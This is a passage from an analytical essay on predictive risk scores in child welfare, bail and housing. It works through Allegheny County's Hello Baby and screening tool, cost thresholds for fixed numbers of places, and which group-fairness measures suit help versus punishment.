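Hello Baby has had no randomised trial. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (*Hello Baby*, 2026) evaluated it for Chapin Hall, a research centre in Chicago, by comparing children born since the programme began with children born in the county in earlier years. Investigations and substantiated investigations (those that confirm maltreatment) both fell, but foster-care placements did not change.

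Comparing a county only with its own past can mislead because other things change too. Hello Baby began six months into the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted schools, clinics and child protection. If teachers and doctors saw fewer families, they would have had fewer chances to report them. Huhr and colleagues call their findings corroborating evidence and say that a stronger causal claim would need the effect to last.

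The lack of change in placements is less surprising. The top tier contains about half of the children whom courts later remove, but only about a third of its families enrol. Even if the top tier's help prevented every removal among enrolled families, total removals would fall by only about a sixth, and a more realistic effect could easily be too small to detect. Still, removal is the event the model predicts and the one the county most wants to prevent, and so far there is no evidence that Hello Baby has prevented any.

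### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. The model actually predicts removal, a decision that caseworkers and judges make. As with arrests, any bias in those decisions carries over into the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite an earlier Michigan study by Jason Baron and others, in which calls about black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

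The county defends predicting removal by arguing that the alternatives are worse. The first AFST also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. An angry neighbour can report a family, but removing a child has to go through a court. Vaithianathan and colleagues chose removal for Hello Baby partly for the same reason.

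Evidence also suggests that the scores pick up real danger. In Colorado, children with higher scores had more of the hospital visits that research links to maltreatment, in every racial and income group that Grimon and Mills examined. Children in Hello Baby's top tier were more than five times as likely as other children to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. These findings are good evidence that the scores measure more than official prejudice, but they do not settle whether the same score means the same danger for a black child and a white child, or for a rich family and a poor one.

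### Families the county already knows

The county's data include a parent's use of county mental-health services but not visits to a private therapist. HRDAG, a non-profit group of data analysts, analysed the AFST for the American Civil Liberties Union. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* reports that using county mental-health programmes, for instance for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, could raise a family's score. The US Department of Justice had already raised concerns that the tool was flagging disabled parents permanently. HRDAG concluded that the AFST could be discriminating against disabled parents, but this does not show that disabled parents lost their children because of it. HRDAG also lists race among the factors behind the score, but Rittenhouse and colleagues say that race is not a predictor.

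A parent can do little about a flag for something in the past. The county responds that a person makes the final decision, and the workers in Wildeman's transcripts were quite willing to discount old history. But when a high score makes investigation the default, a screener who wants to discount it needs a supervisor's agreement.

The designers could also leave such data out. The Colorado model excluded disability as well as race, and it ranked a child whom a court later removed above one who stayed at home 76% of the time. The figure for the AFST was 72% in an internal county report from 2019. The comparison is imperfect because the Colorado model was trained on far more reports, but it suggests that a score can be useful without this information.

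Hello Baby's builders left out medical and psychiatric records because the county has them only for people whose care the government pays for. That removes one source of bias, but the model still uses data on jail, homelessness and past reports. Although anyone can appear in those records, some people are more likely to than others. Deborah Daro, a child-welfare researcher whom the county commissioned to review the plan, listed the model's inputs at that stage in *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (2019). They included earlier reports that the county had decided not to investigate, and Daro pointed out that few of the inputs described how the family was doing now.

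In Hello Baby, this imbalance means that a poor mother with a long file is more likely to be offered a social worker and free nappies, which she can refuse. A wealthier mother with severe depression and no file may get only the helpline number. At the hotline, the same imbalance sends investigators to the poor mother's home and leaves the wealthier mother's children without protection if they are in danger.

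### Scoring people who have not agreed to it

The county scores reported families without their consent, and it is hard to see how it could do otherwise, since a parent who was hurting a child would refuse. Before the AFST existed, screeners could already look up most of the information it uses. According to the county's page on the AFST, an outside ethics review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. Greater accuracy is a reason to prefer the score to a screener's guess, but the scoring is still involuntary.

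Nobody has accused the parents in Hello Baby of anything, so the county has no allegation to justify scoring them without their explicit consent. It tells the mother about the scoring when she has just given birth and goes ahead unless she objects. The model also uses the father's records, though the card about the scoring goes to the mother. An opt-in scheme would respect parents' choices more, but it would probably lose many of the families the programme is meant to reach. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023) describes Destiny, a mother who had fallen behind on her bills after a difficult pregnancy. She turned down help in the hospital but accepted it when someone from Hello Baby contacted her later. The department says mothers like her often hesitate to ask for help because they fear that child protection will get involved.

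Daro saw another advantage in using records. Other home-visiting programmes decide whom to help by interviewing new mothers about things like childhood abuse and drug use, and a mother who distrusts the authorities may well hide the problems that would qualify her. A mother doesn't have to tell a stranger anything to be offered Hello Baby, but the county looks through her records without asking her first.

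### Help or penalty?

A Hello Baby visit counts mostly as help, judged by whether families want it, whether it implies blame, whether they can refuse it and whether it is scarce. A good share of families want it, though far from all. A visit implies no accusation, although Daro warned that if such programmes gave priority to families at high risk of maltreatment, people might think the programmes existed mainly to prevent abuse. Parents can refuse without penalty, and if they accept, the main danger is that a visitor will report them. Places are limited, so a family that gets a team may displace one with a slightly lower score.

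An investigation fails the test of refusal. It also begins with an allegation and can end with an official finding that a parent mistreated a child, so it carries blame even when the screener intends only to protect the child. Using the AFST to choose whom to investigate is therefore punitive for the parents.

The children complicate the test of wanting, because they may want a visit that their parents dread. An investigation can be strongly in the interest of a child who isn't being fed, but strongly against the interest of one who is safe at home. The visits also look like help by the test of scarcity. The county must investigate every report of abuse, but it has limited staff for other reports, so time spent on one family leaves less for the rest. An unnecessary investigation can therefore frighten a family that was managing and keep a child in another home waiting.

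## What a mistake costs when the number of places is fixed

An unnecessary child-protection visit keeps another family waiting only because caseworkers are scarce. When there is no shortage, an official can weigh each case on its own, which makes the calculation simpler.

### Deciding without a limit

Suppose an official decides about one person at a time, with no quota to fill. Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the person's risk is p, selecting them is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of selecting them is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of leaving them out is p × C_FN. Selecting them is the cheaper choice when

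p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) sets out this threshold for any system that sorts cases into two classes. The threshold depends only on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. Someone therefore has to decide how many wrongful releases are as bad as one wrongful detention, but can do so without putting a price on a month in jail.

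If wrongly detaining a defendant is ten times as bad as wrongly releasing one, the threshold for detention is 10/11, or about 91%. This ratio matches the English jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The highest score among the 400 invented defendants from earlier was 70%, so a judge who accepted this ratio would detain none of them.

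If there were enough help for everyone, and missing a person who needs it were twenty times as bad as giving it to a person who does not, the risk threshold for giving help would fall to 1/21, or about 4.8%. All 400 invented housing applicants had a risk of at least 15%, so an office with unlimited flats would house them all, including the 280 who would have managed without. About 95% of people at the threshold would be false positives, but selecting them would still be correct.

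Hospitals call a full trauma team for patients who may have severe injuries. Many turn out not to have them, which is called over-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* cites an American College of Surgeons committee that wants hospitals to miss at most 5% of badly injured patients but suggests that over-triage of up to 35% may be acceptable. Over-triage was much higher among children in Denmark, ranging from 81% to 95% at the four major centres, according to *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*.

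Calling a trauma team for a patient who doesn't need one wastes some staff time on a quiet night. After a bombing, when dozens of casualties arrive at once, the same mistake can take a surgeon away from someone who is bleeding to death. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* warns that over-triage in these incidents limits the resources left for patients who may benefit more.

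### Fixing the number of places

Let k be the number of places and P the number of people who would have the outcome without help. Write TP for the correct selections (true positives), FP for the false positives and FN for the false negatives. Everyone with a place is either a correct selection or a false positive, so TP + FP = k. Everyone who would have the outcome is either selected or missed, so TP + FN = P. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

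FP − FN = k − P

Changing the ranking doesn't change k or P, so a better score that removes one false positive must also remove one false negative. The invented housing office had 100 flats and 120 applicants who would become homeless. Its ranking produced 40 false positives and 60 false negatives, a difference of 20, and any other ranking of the same applicants would produce the same difference.

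Hello Baby, the voluntary programme for new parents, is a real example. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020), in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, tested the model on 13,155 births held out of its training data. The top tier contained 662 of these births, about 5%. Courts had removed 20% of the children in this tier from home by age three, which is the model's precision. Those removals made up 54% of all removals in the sample, which is its recall. These percentages imply the counts in the middle row of this table.

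| How the county fills 662 places | Correct selections | False positives | Missed children |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 | 650 | 232 |
| With the model | 132 | 530 | 112 |
| With a perfect ranking | 244 | 418 | 0 |

In every row, the false positives exceed the missed children by 418, which is 662 minus 244.

The abstract of the 2025 paper by Vaithianathan and colleagues swaps these figures, giving 19.93% as recall and 54.10% as precision, and one of the paper's tables mislabels them the same way. The sentence that describes the figures has them the right way round, and the arithmetic confirms this. If precision were 54%, courts would have removed 358 of the 662 children, but they removed only about 244 in the whole sample.

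Given one child whom a court removed and one whom it did not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 93% of the time. Yet four out of five families in the top tier are false positives, mostly because removal is rare. Courts remove fewer than 2 children in 100, and the tier includes 5 in 100, so even with a perfect ranking, only about 37% of the tier would be true positives. The model's ranking errors account for 112 of the 530 false positives, and the size of the tier accounts for the rest.

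Recall is misleading when a programme has very few places. For *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) worked with Johnson County, Kansas, which could offer mental-health outreach to 500 people over four months to keep them out of jail. They point out that when a programme can reach only a small share of the people in need, even a highly predictive model will miss nearly all of them, so its recall will be low.

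### What the costs still decide

With k fixed, the total cost of mistakes is C_FP × FP + C_FN × FN. Replacing FP with k − TP and FN with P − TP turns this into

C_FP × k + C_FN × P − (C_FP + C_FN) × TP

The first two terms are the same for every ranking, and the last shrinks the total most when TP is as large as possible. The best list is therefore the one with the most correct selections, whatever the two costs are. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove the general version of this result in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*.

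So a county official most concerned about waste and one most concerned about missing children should pick the same 662 families, though they will disagree about whether 662 is the right number. Giving places to the whole top tier fills 132 places that are needed and 530 that are not, which is worthwhile if missing a child is at least four times as bad as filling a place needlessly. The middle tier had 3,204 births and a removal rate of 3.2%, or about 104 children. Extending the same help to that whole tier would add about 3,100 needless places, and would be worthwhile only if missing a child were about thirty times as bad as filling a place needlessly.

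Both ratios assume that the help always works. If it prevented one removal in five, they would rise to about 20 and 150. An official who wants to expand the programme therefore has to judge how well it works as well as how much a child's safety is worth.

Costs can change the ranking if they differ from person to person. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, says they do in many applications. Suppose one applicant has a 50% chance of being homeless for one month and another has a 40% chance of being homeless for three months. A score that predicts only whether someone becomes homeless ranks the first applicant higher, even though the second can expect to spend more time homeless (1.2 months, compared with 0.5).

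The cost ratio is irrelevant only when the number of places is fixed. Suppose the county used the same model to decide which newborn babies to take into care. It would not have to take 662 of them, so the threshold formula would apply again. In *Predictive analytics in child protection*, the child-protection scholar Eileen Munro (2019) notes that wrongly removing a child and wrongly leaving one in danger both do serious harm, first to the child and the family. If the court counted a wrongful removal as ten times worse than wrongly leaving a child in danger, it would need a risk of at least 91% to remove a child, but the average in the top tier is 20%. The score would therefore be indefensible as grounds for removal, although it is good enough for offering nappies and a social worker.

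### Who bears the cost of a needless place

Vaithianathan and colleagues write that a false positive in Hello Baby is unlikely to harm the family that gets the place, but that children with higher needs then go without help.

How often a needless place displaces someone who needed it depends on how k compares with P. The invented housing office had fewer flats than people who would become homeless, so each of its 40 needless flats could have gone to one of the 60 people it missed. Hello Baby's top tier has more places than there are children whom courts would remove, so at most 112 of its 530 needless places kept out a child who needed one. The county could have reassigned the other 418 only to families who would also have managed without them.

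Nobody can do this count when the county allocates a place. The county then knows only that it passed over a family ranked just below the cut-off, whose risk was slightly lower. Daro found little research to suggest that families just below the cut-off on most screening questionnaires need help much less than those just above it. She writes that the cut-offs can change with the number of places available locally.

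The displaced family usually does not know that it has lost anything, because no one tells the family in 663rd place that it narrowly missed getting a social worker. A man whom a court wrongly detains knows what has happened to him and can appeal. An agency that relies on complaints to find its errors will therefore learn of far fewer when it rations help than when it imposes penalties, even if it makes just as many.

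Displacement can also happen between programmes. Daro warned that if existing home-visiting services gave priority to the families with the highest scores, they might have fewer places for the less troubled families they had served successfully. Research on such services also finds that families dealing with addiction, homelessness or violence struggle to take full part. The services may therefore turn away some families who would have gained more than those admitted, because a ranking by risk does not measure how much each family would gain.

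Refusals reduce the loss a little. If a family that was managing well turns down its place, staff can offer the place to someone else, as long as they keep working down the list.

### What one more place is worth

An extra place goes to the first person the office would otherwise exclude. Its value is that person's expected benefit, meaning the difference the help is predicted to make to them.

In Hello Baby, the family in 663rd place has a risk between the 20% average of the top tier and the 3.2% average of the middle tier. If that risk is 8% and the programme prevents one removal in five, an extra place has a 1.6% chance of preventing a removal, so the county would need about 60 such places to prevent one. In the top tier, it would need an average of 25. A budget request based on the programme's past successes per place would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of extra places, because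 the families at highest risk already have places.

The same figures can be used to estimate the value of a better model. If the families just below the line have a risk of 8%, 100 extra places would reach about eight more children whom a court would otherwise remove. A new model that reached eight more such children with the same 662 places would achieve as much without another social worker. But it would not help the families still below the line, and at some point the only way to miss fewer people is to fund more places.

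The county can also use the threshold formula to set its budget. Each extra place goes to someone with a lower risk than the last person, so the county should keep adding places until the next person's risk falls to the threshold it would use if there were no limit. If it stops earlier, it leaves out people it ought to help by its own estimate of the costs.

### Successful help looks like a mistake

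The figures for Hello Baby come from children born between 2012 and 2015, before the programme existed. Once it is running, any removals it prevents will lower those figures. If it prevents 33 of the 132 removals in the top tier, an analyst who checks the records three years later will find 99 removals among 662 children. The analyst will report that precision has dropped from 20% to 15% and recall from 54% to 47%. The model is as good as before, and both figures fell only because 33 children stayed at home. If the programme prevented every removal in the top tier, both would be zero.

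Vaithianathan and colleagues define a false positive as a family that would have had no bad outcome "regardless of services". That is the right definition, but nobody can check it for a family that received the services. If a mother is coping well at the end of three years, her file looks the same whether or not she needed the help.

This is a problem for anyone who manages such a programme by its accuracy figures. A manager judged on precision would score best by giving places to families the programme could not help. To find out whether the places went to the right people, the county has to estimate what would have happened to the families who got them if they had not, using either similar families who went without or a trial that allocates some places at random.

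### Harmed, or only not helped

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the county does not wrong the families it misses, because it did not hurt them and at worst failed to help.

Harming someone is different from not helping them, which is part of the reason a ratio of ten to one seems natural for a jail and absurd for a food bank. But the difference matters less for rationing than it appears to. If C_FN is set to zero, so that missing someone counts as no loss, the best ranking for a fixed number of places is still the one with the most correct selections, though there is no longer a case for funding any places. The objection is therefore about how much help a county must pay for, and a county that has already paid for 662 places has settled that question. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the county as having an "ethical obligation" to give priority to the children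 with the greatest risks when places are limited. A careless ranking would breach that obligation even though it took nothing from anyone.

An early plan for Hello Baby tested the objection. The county meant to offer the intensive service to 240 babies a year and withhold it from another 110 whose scores also qualified, to measure whether the service worked. Veale (2019) reviewed the plan for the county in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*. The 110 would have lost nothing, since they could still use the services open to everyone. Veale still thought it important to look for a more proportionate method, such as comparing the families with similar ones at hospitals outside the pilot.

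Whether those 110 families would have had a grievance depends on the budget. If the county could afford only 240 places, some qualifying families had to go without, and choosing them by lot helped just as many families as choosing them by score would have. The county could defend itself by telling a mother in the comparison group, truthfully, that someone with a similar need had her place. If the county could afford 350 places, it had no such defence, because she went without for the sake of the study.

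### When a place is a burden

Giving a family a place it does not need can harm that family, though the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. In *Ethical Analysis*, their review of the county's hotline model, Dare and Gambrill (2017) point out that a family labelled high-risk may be stigmatised for something it will never do. The label may even make the bad outcome more likely. They also note the principle from medical screening that there should be a treatment for the condition being screened for. If the help does not work, even a correctly selected family gets only the label.

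Veale saw that receiving Hello Baby's intensive service could by itself reveal that a family's score was above a certain level. The county responded by opening other routes into the programme, but at first its case-management system still marked which referrals came from the model. Daro worried that knowing this might make visitors less forgiving of small problems and quicker to report them.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services disagrees, calling any such surveillance effects "empirically trivial" in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) and citing a single research article from 2017. The later finding that investigations fell after Hello Baby began is somewhat reassuring, although the pandemic makes it hard to interpret.

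A small burden that is the same for every family does not change the ranking, but it can make places at the bottom of the list not worth filling. Courts removed about 8 of the 9,289 children in Hello Baby's lowest tier. If the intensive service prevented one removal in five, a place given to one of these families would have about a one in 6,000 chance of preventing a removal. A visit would do more harm than good if it raised the family's chance of a needless investigation even very slightly. An office that still has places left when it reaches these families should leave those places empty or spend the money on something else.

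## Which measure of group fairness fits help and which fits punishment

An office can give every place to the highest-risk person available and still make most of its mistakes about one group. Checking for this requires comparing groups, such as black and white applicants, on some measure of error. The COMPAS dispute showed that two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

### The fairness tree

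The fairness tree, a flow chart for choosing a measure, appears in a textbook chapter by Rodolfa and colleagues and is also associated with Aequitas, a free toolkit for auditing models. The choice depends on whether an intervention punishes people or assists them. When a judge denies bail, mistakes harm the people who go to jail needlessly, so the tree leads to measures based on false positives. When an agency hands out a food subsidy, mistakes harm the hungry families who don't get it, so the tree leads to measures based on false negatives.

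A larger group will usually have more people wrongly jailed, so to compare groups on false positives it makes sense to divide the number wrongly jailed by the size of the group. Dividing the same count by the number of people jailed in the group gives the false discovery rate, the share of the group's prisoners who should be free, which is 100% minus precision. Dividing it by the number of innocent people in the group gives the false positive rate, which ProPublica used to compare COMPAS scores.

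False negatives can be compared in the same four ways. The false omission rate is the share of people left out who have the outcome. The false negative rate is the share of people in need whom the programme misses, which equals 100% minus recall.

When a programme can reach only a small share of the people in need, Rodolfa and colleagues recommend comparing recall across groups. Groups with equal recall also have equal false negative rates, but a gap is easier to see in recall. If a programme reaches 2% of the people in need in one group and 1% in another, the first group's chances are twice as good, yet the false negative rates, 98% and 99%, look almost the same.

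The right measure of group fairness depends on which prediction the model counts as positive. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which studies systems that warn schools about struggling students, counts a prediction of success as positive. A false positive is then a struggling student the school is not warned about, so audits of this kind of help should compare false positives across groups.

### Why the measures conflict

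Chouldechova proved that two groups with different base rates cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates, except in extreme cases. The proof starts with a group of N people with base rate p, and a score with precision v and recall r.

1. Of the pN people who would have the outcome, the score selects r × p × N.
2. For each correct selection there are (1 − v)/v false positives. At a precision of 75%, for example, there is one false positive for every three correct selections.
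3. The number of false positives is therefore r × p × N × (1 − v)/v.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would not have the outcome gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score makes no false positives or finds nobody. In that case, each group's false positive rate is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is its base rate. The COMPAS base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes p/(1 − p) 1.04 and 0.64. Even with equal precision and recall, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

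The proof assumes fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to how an institution classifies them. If one group finds it harder to comply, the institution can still achieve equal error rates and equal precision, but only by making its decisions carry greater consequences for that group. Few people would call that fairer, and the approach doesn't help a housing office, because applicants mostly do not choose to become homeless.

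### One ranking, two readings

Suppose an institution scores two groups of 1,000 people and selects the 400 at highest risk. The scores are calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 50% risk | 300 | 100 |
| People at 20% risk | 500 | 300 |
| People at 5% risk | 200 | 600 |
| Would have the outcome | 260 | 140 |
| Selected | 300 | 100 |
| Selected, and would have the outcome | 150 | 50 |
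| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 58% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |

The same scores and the same selections can disadvantage either group, depending on what selection means. If it means detention, group A is treated worse, because someone in A who would not have been arrested again is about three and a half times as likely to go to jail as such a person in B. If it means a flat, group B is treated worse, because an applicant who would otherwise become homeless has a 58% chance of getting one in A and a 36% chance in B.

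The COMPAS figures also change direction when the score is used to offer help. Among defendants who were arrested again, 72% of black defendants and 52% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. If Broward County had offered support to everyone with a higher-risk score, it would have missed a larger share of the white defendants who needed it. Chouldechova limited her analysis to penalties for this reason, noting that a high score on the PCRA, which US federal courts use to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, may bring a benefit.

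The tree's two branches leave out some of what matters about penalties. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) defines an allocation as fair if the people who should be selected have the same chance of selection in every group, whether or not they want to be selected. In policing, an offender's chance of arrest should therefore not depend on the district. By this standard too, group A is treated worse in the table, because the police catch 58% of its offenders and 36% of B's. The victims of B's offenders may think they are the ones treated badly, since those offenders are less likely to be caught.

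The measures on the help branch also disagree. The programme misses 110 people in A and 90 in B, and the groups are the same size, so A is worse off by a simple count. A is also worse off by the false omission rate, which is 16% in A and 10% in B. But that rate mostly reflects how much need there was to begin with. If the office had no flats at all, it would treat everyone alike, yet the false omission rate would be 26% in A and 14% in B, while recall would be zero in both. Recall is therefore the better measure of how an office shares out its places, though it is a poor measure of how much hardship remains.

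### Moving places between groups

To equalise recall, the office has to take flats from people in A at 50% risk and offer them to people in B at 20% risk. Each transfer reaches 0.5 fewer people in A who would have become homeless and 0.2 more in B. If x is the number of flats moved, recall is equal when

(150 − 0.5x)/260 = (50 + 0.2x)/140

This gives x ≈ 66. The second row of the table below shows the result, and the others show alternatives.

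| How the office fills 400 flats | Flats to A | Flats to B | Recall in A | Recall in B | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 300 | 100 | 58% | 36% | 200 |
| Equal recall | 234 | 166 | 45% | 45% | 180 |
| Same number for each group | 200 | 200 | 38% | 50% | 170 |
| Recall in proportion to base rate | 312 | 88 | 59% | 31% | 196 |

With equal recall, about 20 more people become homeless. The scores are still calibrated because the office changed only the threshold for each group, but precision falls to 38% in group B and stays at 50% in group A.

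The last row follows a rule of thumb that Rodolfa and colleagues have used when past injustice has made one group needier. They aim for recall in proportion to each group's base rate, so that the programme narrows the gap in need. In this example, the rule would move 12 flats from B to A, while equal recall would move flats from A to B. An office therefore has to decide why one group's need is greater before it corrects a ranking, and it cannot learn this from the scores.

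With money for about 154 more flats, the office could raise B's recall to 58% without taking a flat from anyone in A. A court could equalise false positive rates in two ways, both with obvious drawbacks. It could release 214 of the 300 people it holds from A, about 107 of whom would be arrested again. Or it could detain 155 more people from B, about 124 of whom would not have been arrested again. The second option would equalise the rates without making anyone in A better off.

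### What equal recall costs in practice

Rodolfa and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost by equalising recall across groups in four settings where help was scarce: the Johnson County mental-health programme, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for teachers' crowdfunding requests in the United States. All the original models had large gaps in recall between groups. In Johnson County, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for black people.

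The researchers chose a threshold for each group to make recall equal across groups on one period's data, then applied those thresholds to the next period, as a real programme would have to. The gaps in recall shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

The loss in the invented example is five points because each reassigned flat goes from someone at 50% risk to someone at 20%. Real scores change more gradually, so most places in the study probably moved between people just above the cutoff and people just below it. The study measured precision and recall against recorded events such as jail bookings, so it cannot show whether the records were fair.

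Some trade-offs are small even when help costs more for one group. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, simulated a programme that pays for rides to court. They based it on Boston, where black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the most efficient plan got 730 more people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to black residents. Giving them half the rides lowered the increase from 730 people to 710.

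Equalising error rates makes less sense when help is not scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also examined diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. Screening everyone above that line misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Doctors could make both rates 0.7% by screening white patients above 0.9% risk and Asian patients above 2.5%. But some white patients would then have unnecessary tests, and some Asian patients would miss tests they needed. Withholding a test from an Asian patient would not help any white patient, so using the same threshold for everyone is better.

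### When one group is harder to predict

Equal recall can greatly reduce how many at-risk people get help if an office knows much less about one group. Suppose there are 100 places for two groups of 1,000, each with a base rate of 20%. Group C has detailed files, and the model scores 100 of its members at 80% risk. Group D has sparse files, so the model scores everyone in it at 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but ranking by risk gives every place to C and reaches 80 people who would have had the outcome.

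To equalize recall, the office would have to give 20 places to C and 80 to D, reaching 16 people in each group and reducing the total from 80 to 32. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that when groups have equal base rates, equal recall tends to send most of the places to the group the institution knows less about. In extreme cases, almost nobody who gets a place needs it.

One proposed rule, proportional fairness, maximises the product of the numbers of people correctly selected in each group when the groups are of equal size. In the example, it gives 50 places to each group and reaches 40 people in C and 10 in D. With two groups of equal size and calibrated scores, it always reaches at least half as many people as a ranking by risk. Another proposed rule compares the number of people reached in each group with the number the office could have reached by giving that group every place, and it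 also splits the places evenly here.

A milder form of the problem occurs with health records. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues trained a model to predict depression from a national register in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023). In some groups, the model ranked a person with depression above one without it 75% of the time, and in others only 60%. People in the easier-to-predict groups tended to get more extreme scores, so a programme that started at the top of the list would reach them first. Better records for the other groups would narrow the gap without taking a place from anyone who needed it.

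### The trouble with equal precision

Northpointe defended COMPAS partly by arguing that its predictions were equally precise for black and white defendants. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz found in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) that equalising precision can lead a decision-maker to reject the most promising people in one group, which is a reason against requiring it of a programme that rations help.

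In one example, a bank earns 7 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 3 on a loan that the borrower doesn't. In a group of 20,000 applicants, 39% would repay, and in a group of 2,000, 60% would. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to anyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying, and its precision (the share of its loans that are repaid) is 51% in the large group and 63% in the small one. The cheapest way to equalise precision is to make it 56% in both groups. Because 56% is below the small group's overall repayment rate of 60%, the bank lends to everyone in that group except the applicants most likely to repay, those with more than an 84% chance.

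The same arithmetic applies to help. If an office has to match a precision lower than one group's base rate, it must pass over some of the people in that group who most need a place. Baumann and colleagues show that if it also had to equalise the false omission rate, it would have to pass over higher-risk people in favour of lower-risk people in every group but one. Equal recall never requires this, because the office can always raise a group's recall by lowering its threshold and working down its list in order.

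### Biased records harm different groups

Records also contain errors, and who is harmed by them depends on what the score is used for. Closer policing of a neighbourhood raises its residents' scores, which makes a court more likely to detain them and a housing office more likely to give them a flat. People with few official records have low scores, which make detention less likely but push them down a housing waiting list. Similarly, a mother with no official file may miss out on a Hello Baby visit.

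Comparing error rates may not reveal the problem, since the auditor calculates them from the same records. Suppose the records show that the court correctly detained 150 people in group A, but 30 of them would have been arrested only for conduct that the police ignore in group B. If the auditor counted those 30 as false positives, A's false positive rate would rise from 20% to 23%. Now suppose the score is used to allocate flats, and 60 more people in group B would become homeless without any agency noticing. True recall in B would then be 25%, not the recorded 36%. If the office moved 66 flats from A to B to equalise recorded recall, true recall would still be about 32% in B and 45% in A.

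A group can also have too many records of one kind and too few of another. Allegheny County's housing score uses both jail bookings and psychiatric hospital stays, so people the police see often and doctors see rarely could gain from one record and lose from the other. This is one reason racial disparities in housing scores are hard to interpret.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that relies less on the doubtful part of the records. If nobody knows how many innocent people a group contains, an auditor can divide the number wrongly jailed by the size of the whole group. For help, the false omission rate has a practical advantage over recall because it counts only people who went without help. Successful help lowers recorded recall, as in the Hello Baby example, so recall could look lowest in the group where the help worked best.

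### Are group rates the right thing to compare?

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, a philosophy paper, argues that unequal error rates do not make a score unfair. In its central example, everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a lottery sends each person to one of two rooms. In the first room, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In the second, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. On average, half the coins in each room will land heads.

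The best possible forecaster reads each coin's chance of heads from its label, ignores the rooms and predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. This forecaster misses 10% of the people whose coins land heads in the first room and 40% in the second. The false positive rates are 30% and 40%, and precision is 75% and 60%. The forecast treats no one worse because of their room, so the paper concludes that a score can be fair without any of these measures being equal. Of the eleven criteria it examines, it rejects all except calibration within each group as requirements of fairness.

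The example shows that group B's low recall does not prove that a housing score is biased, but low recall may still do harm. If heads meant becoming homeless and the forecast decided who got a flat, people in need in the second room would go without four times as often as those in the first. The paper allows that the unfairness may lie in how people use a prediction, and it mentions different thresholds for different groups as a possible response. Race also differs from a room assigned by lottery, since it affects people's lives and what officials record about them.

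Others also reject the conclusion about scores. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether even calibration is necessary, since people do not usually think an employer's hiring judgements are unfairly biased just because they are uncalibrated. It leaves room for correcting unequal false positive rates after a model has made its predictions.

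Beigang (2022) proposes two separate tests in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*. The test of predictive fairness is whether a model makes systematic errors about a group. The test of allocative fairness is whether the decision rule would give the good to the right people if every prediction were perfect.

One of his examples is a system that chooses former offenders for extra monitoring based only on their neighbourhood. If the predictions were perfect, the system would monitor exactly the people who went on to offend, which would be fair if those people deserved monitoring. But the actual predictions are worse for non-white people, so the model needs fixing. In another example, a university accurately predicts which applicants will succeed and admits half of those without dyslexia but only a quarter of those with it. If dyslexia should not affect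 admission, better predictions won't help, and the university has to change its rule.

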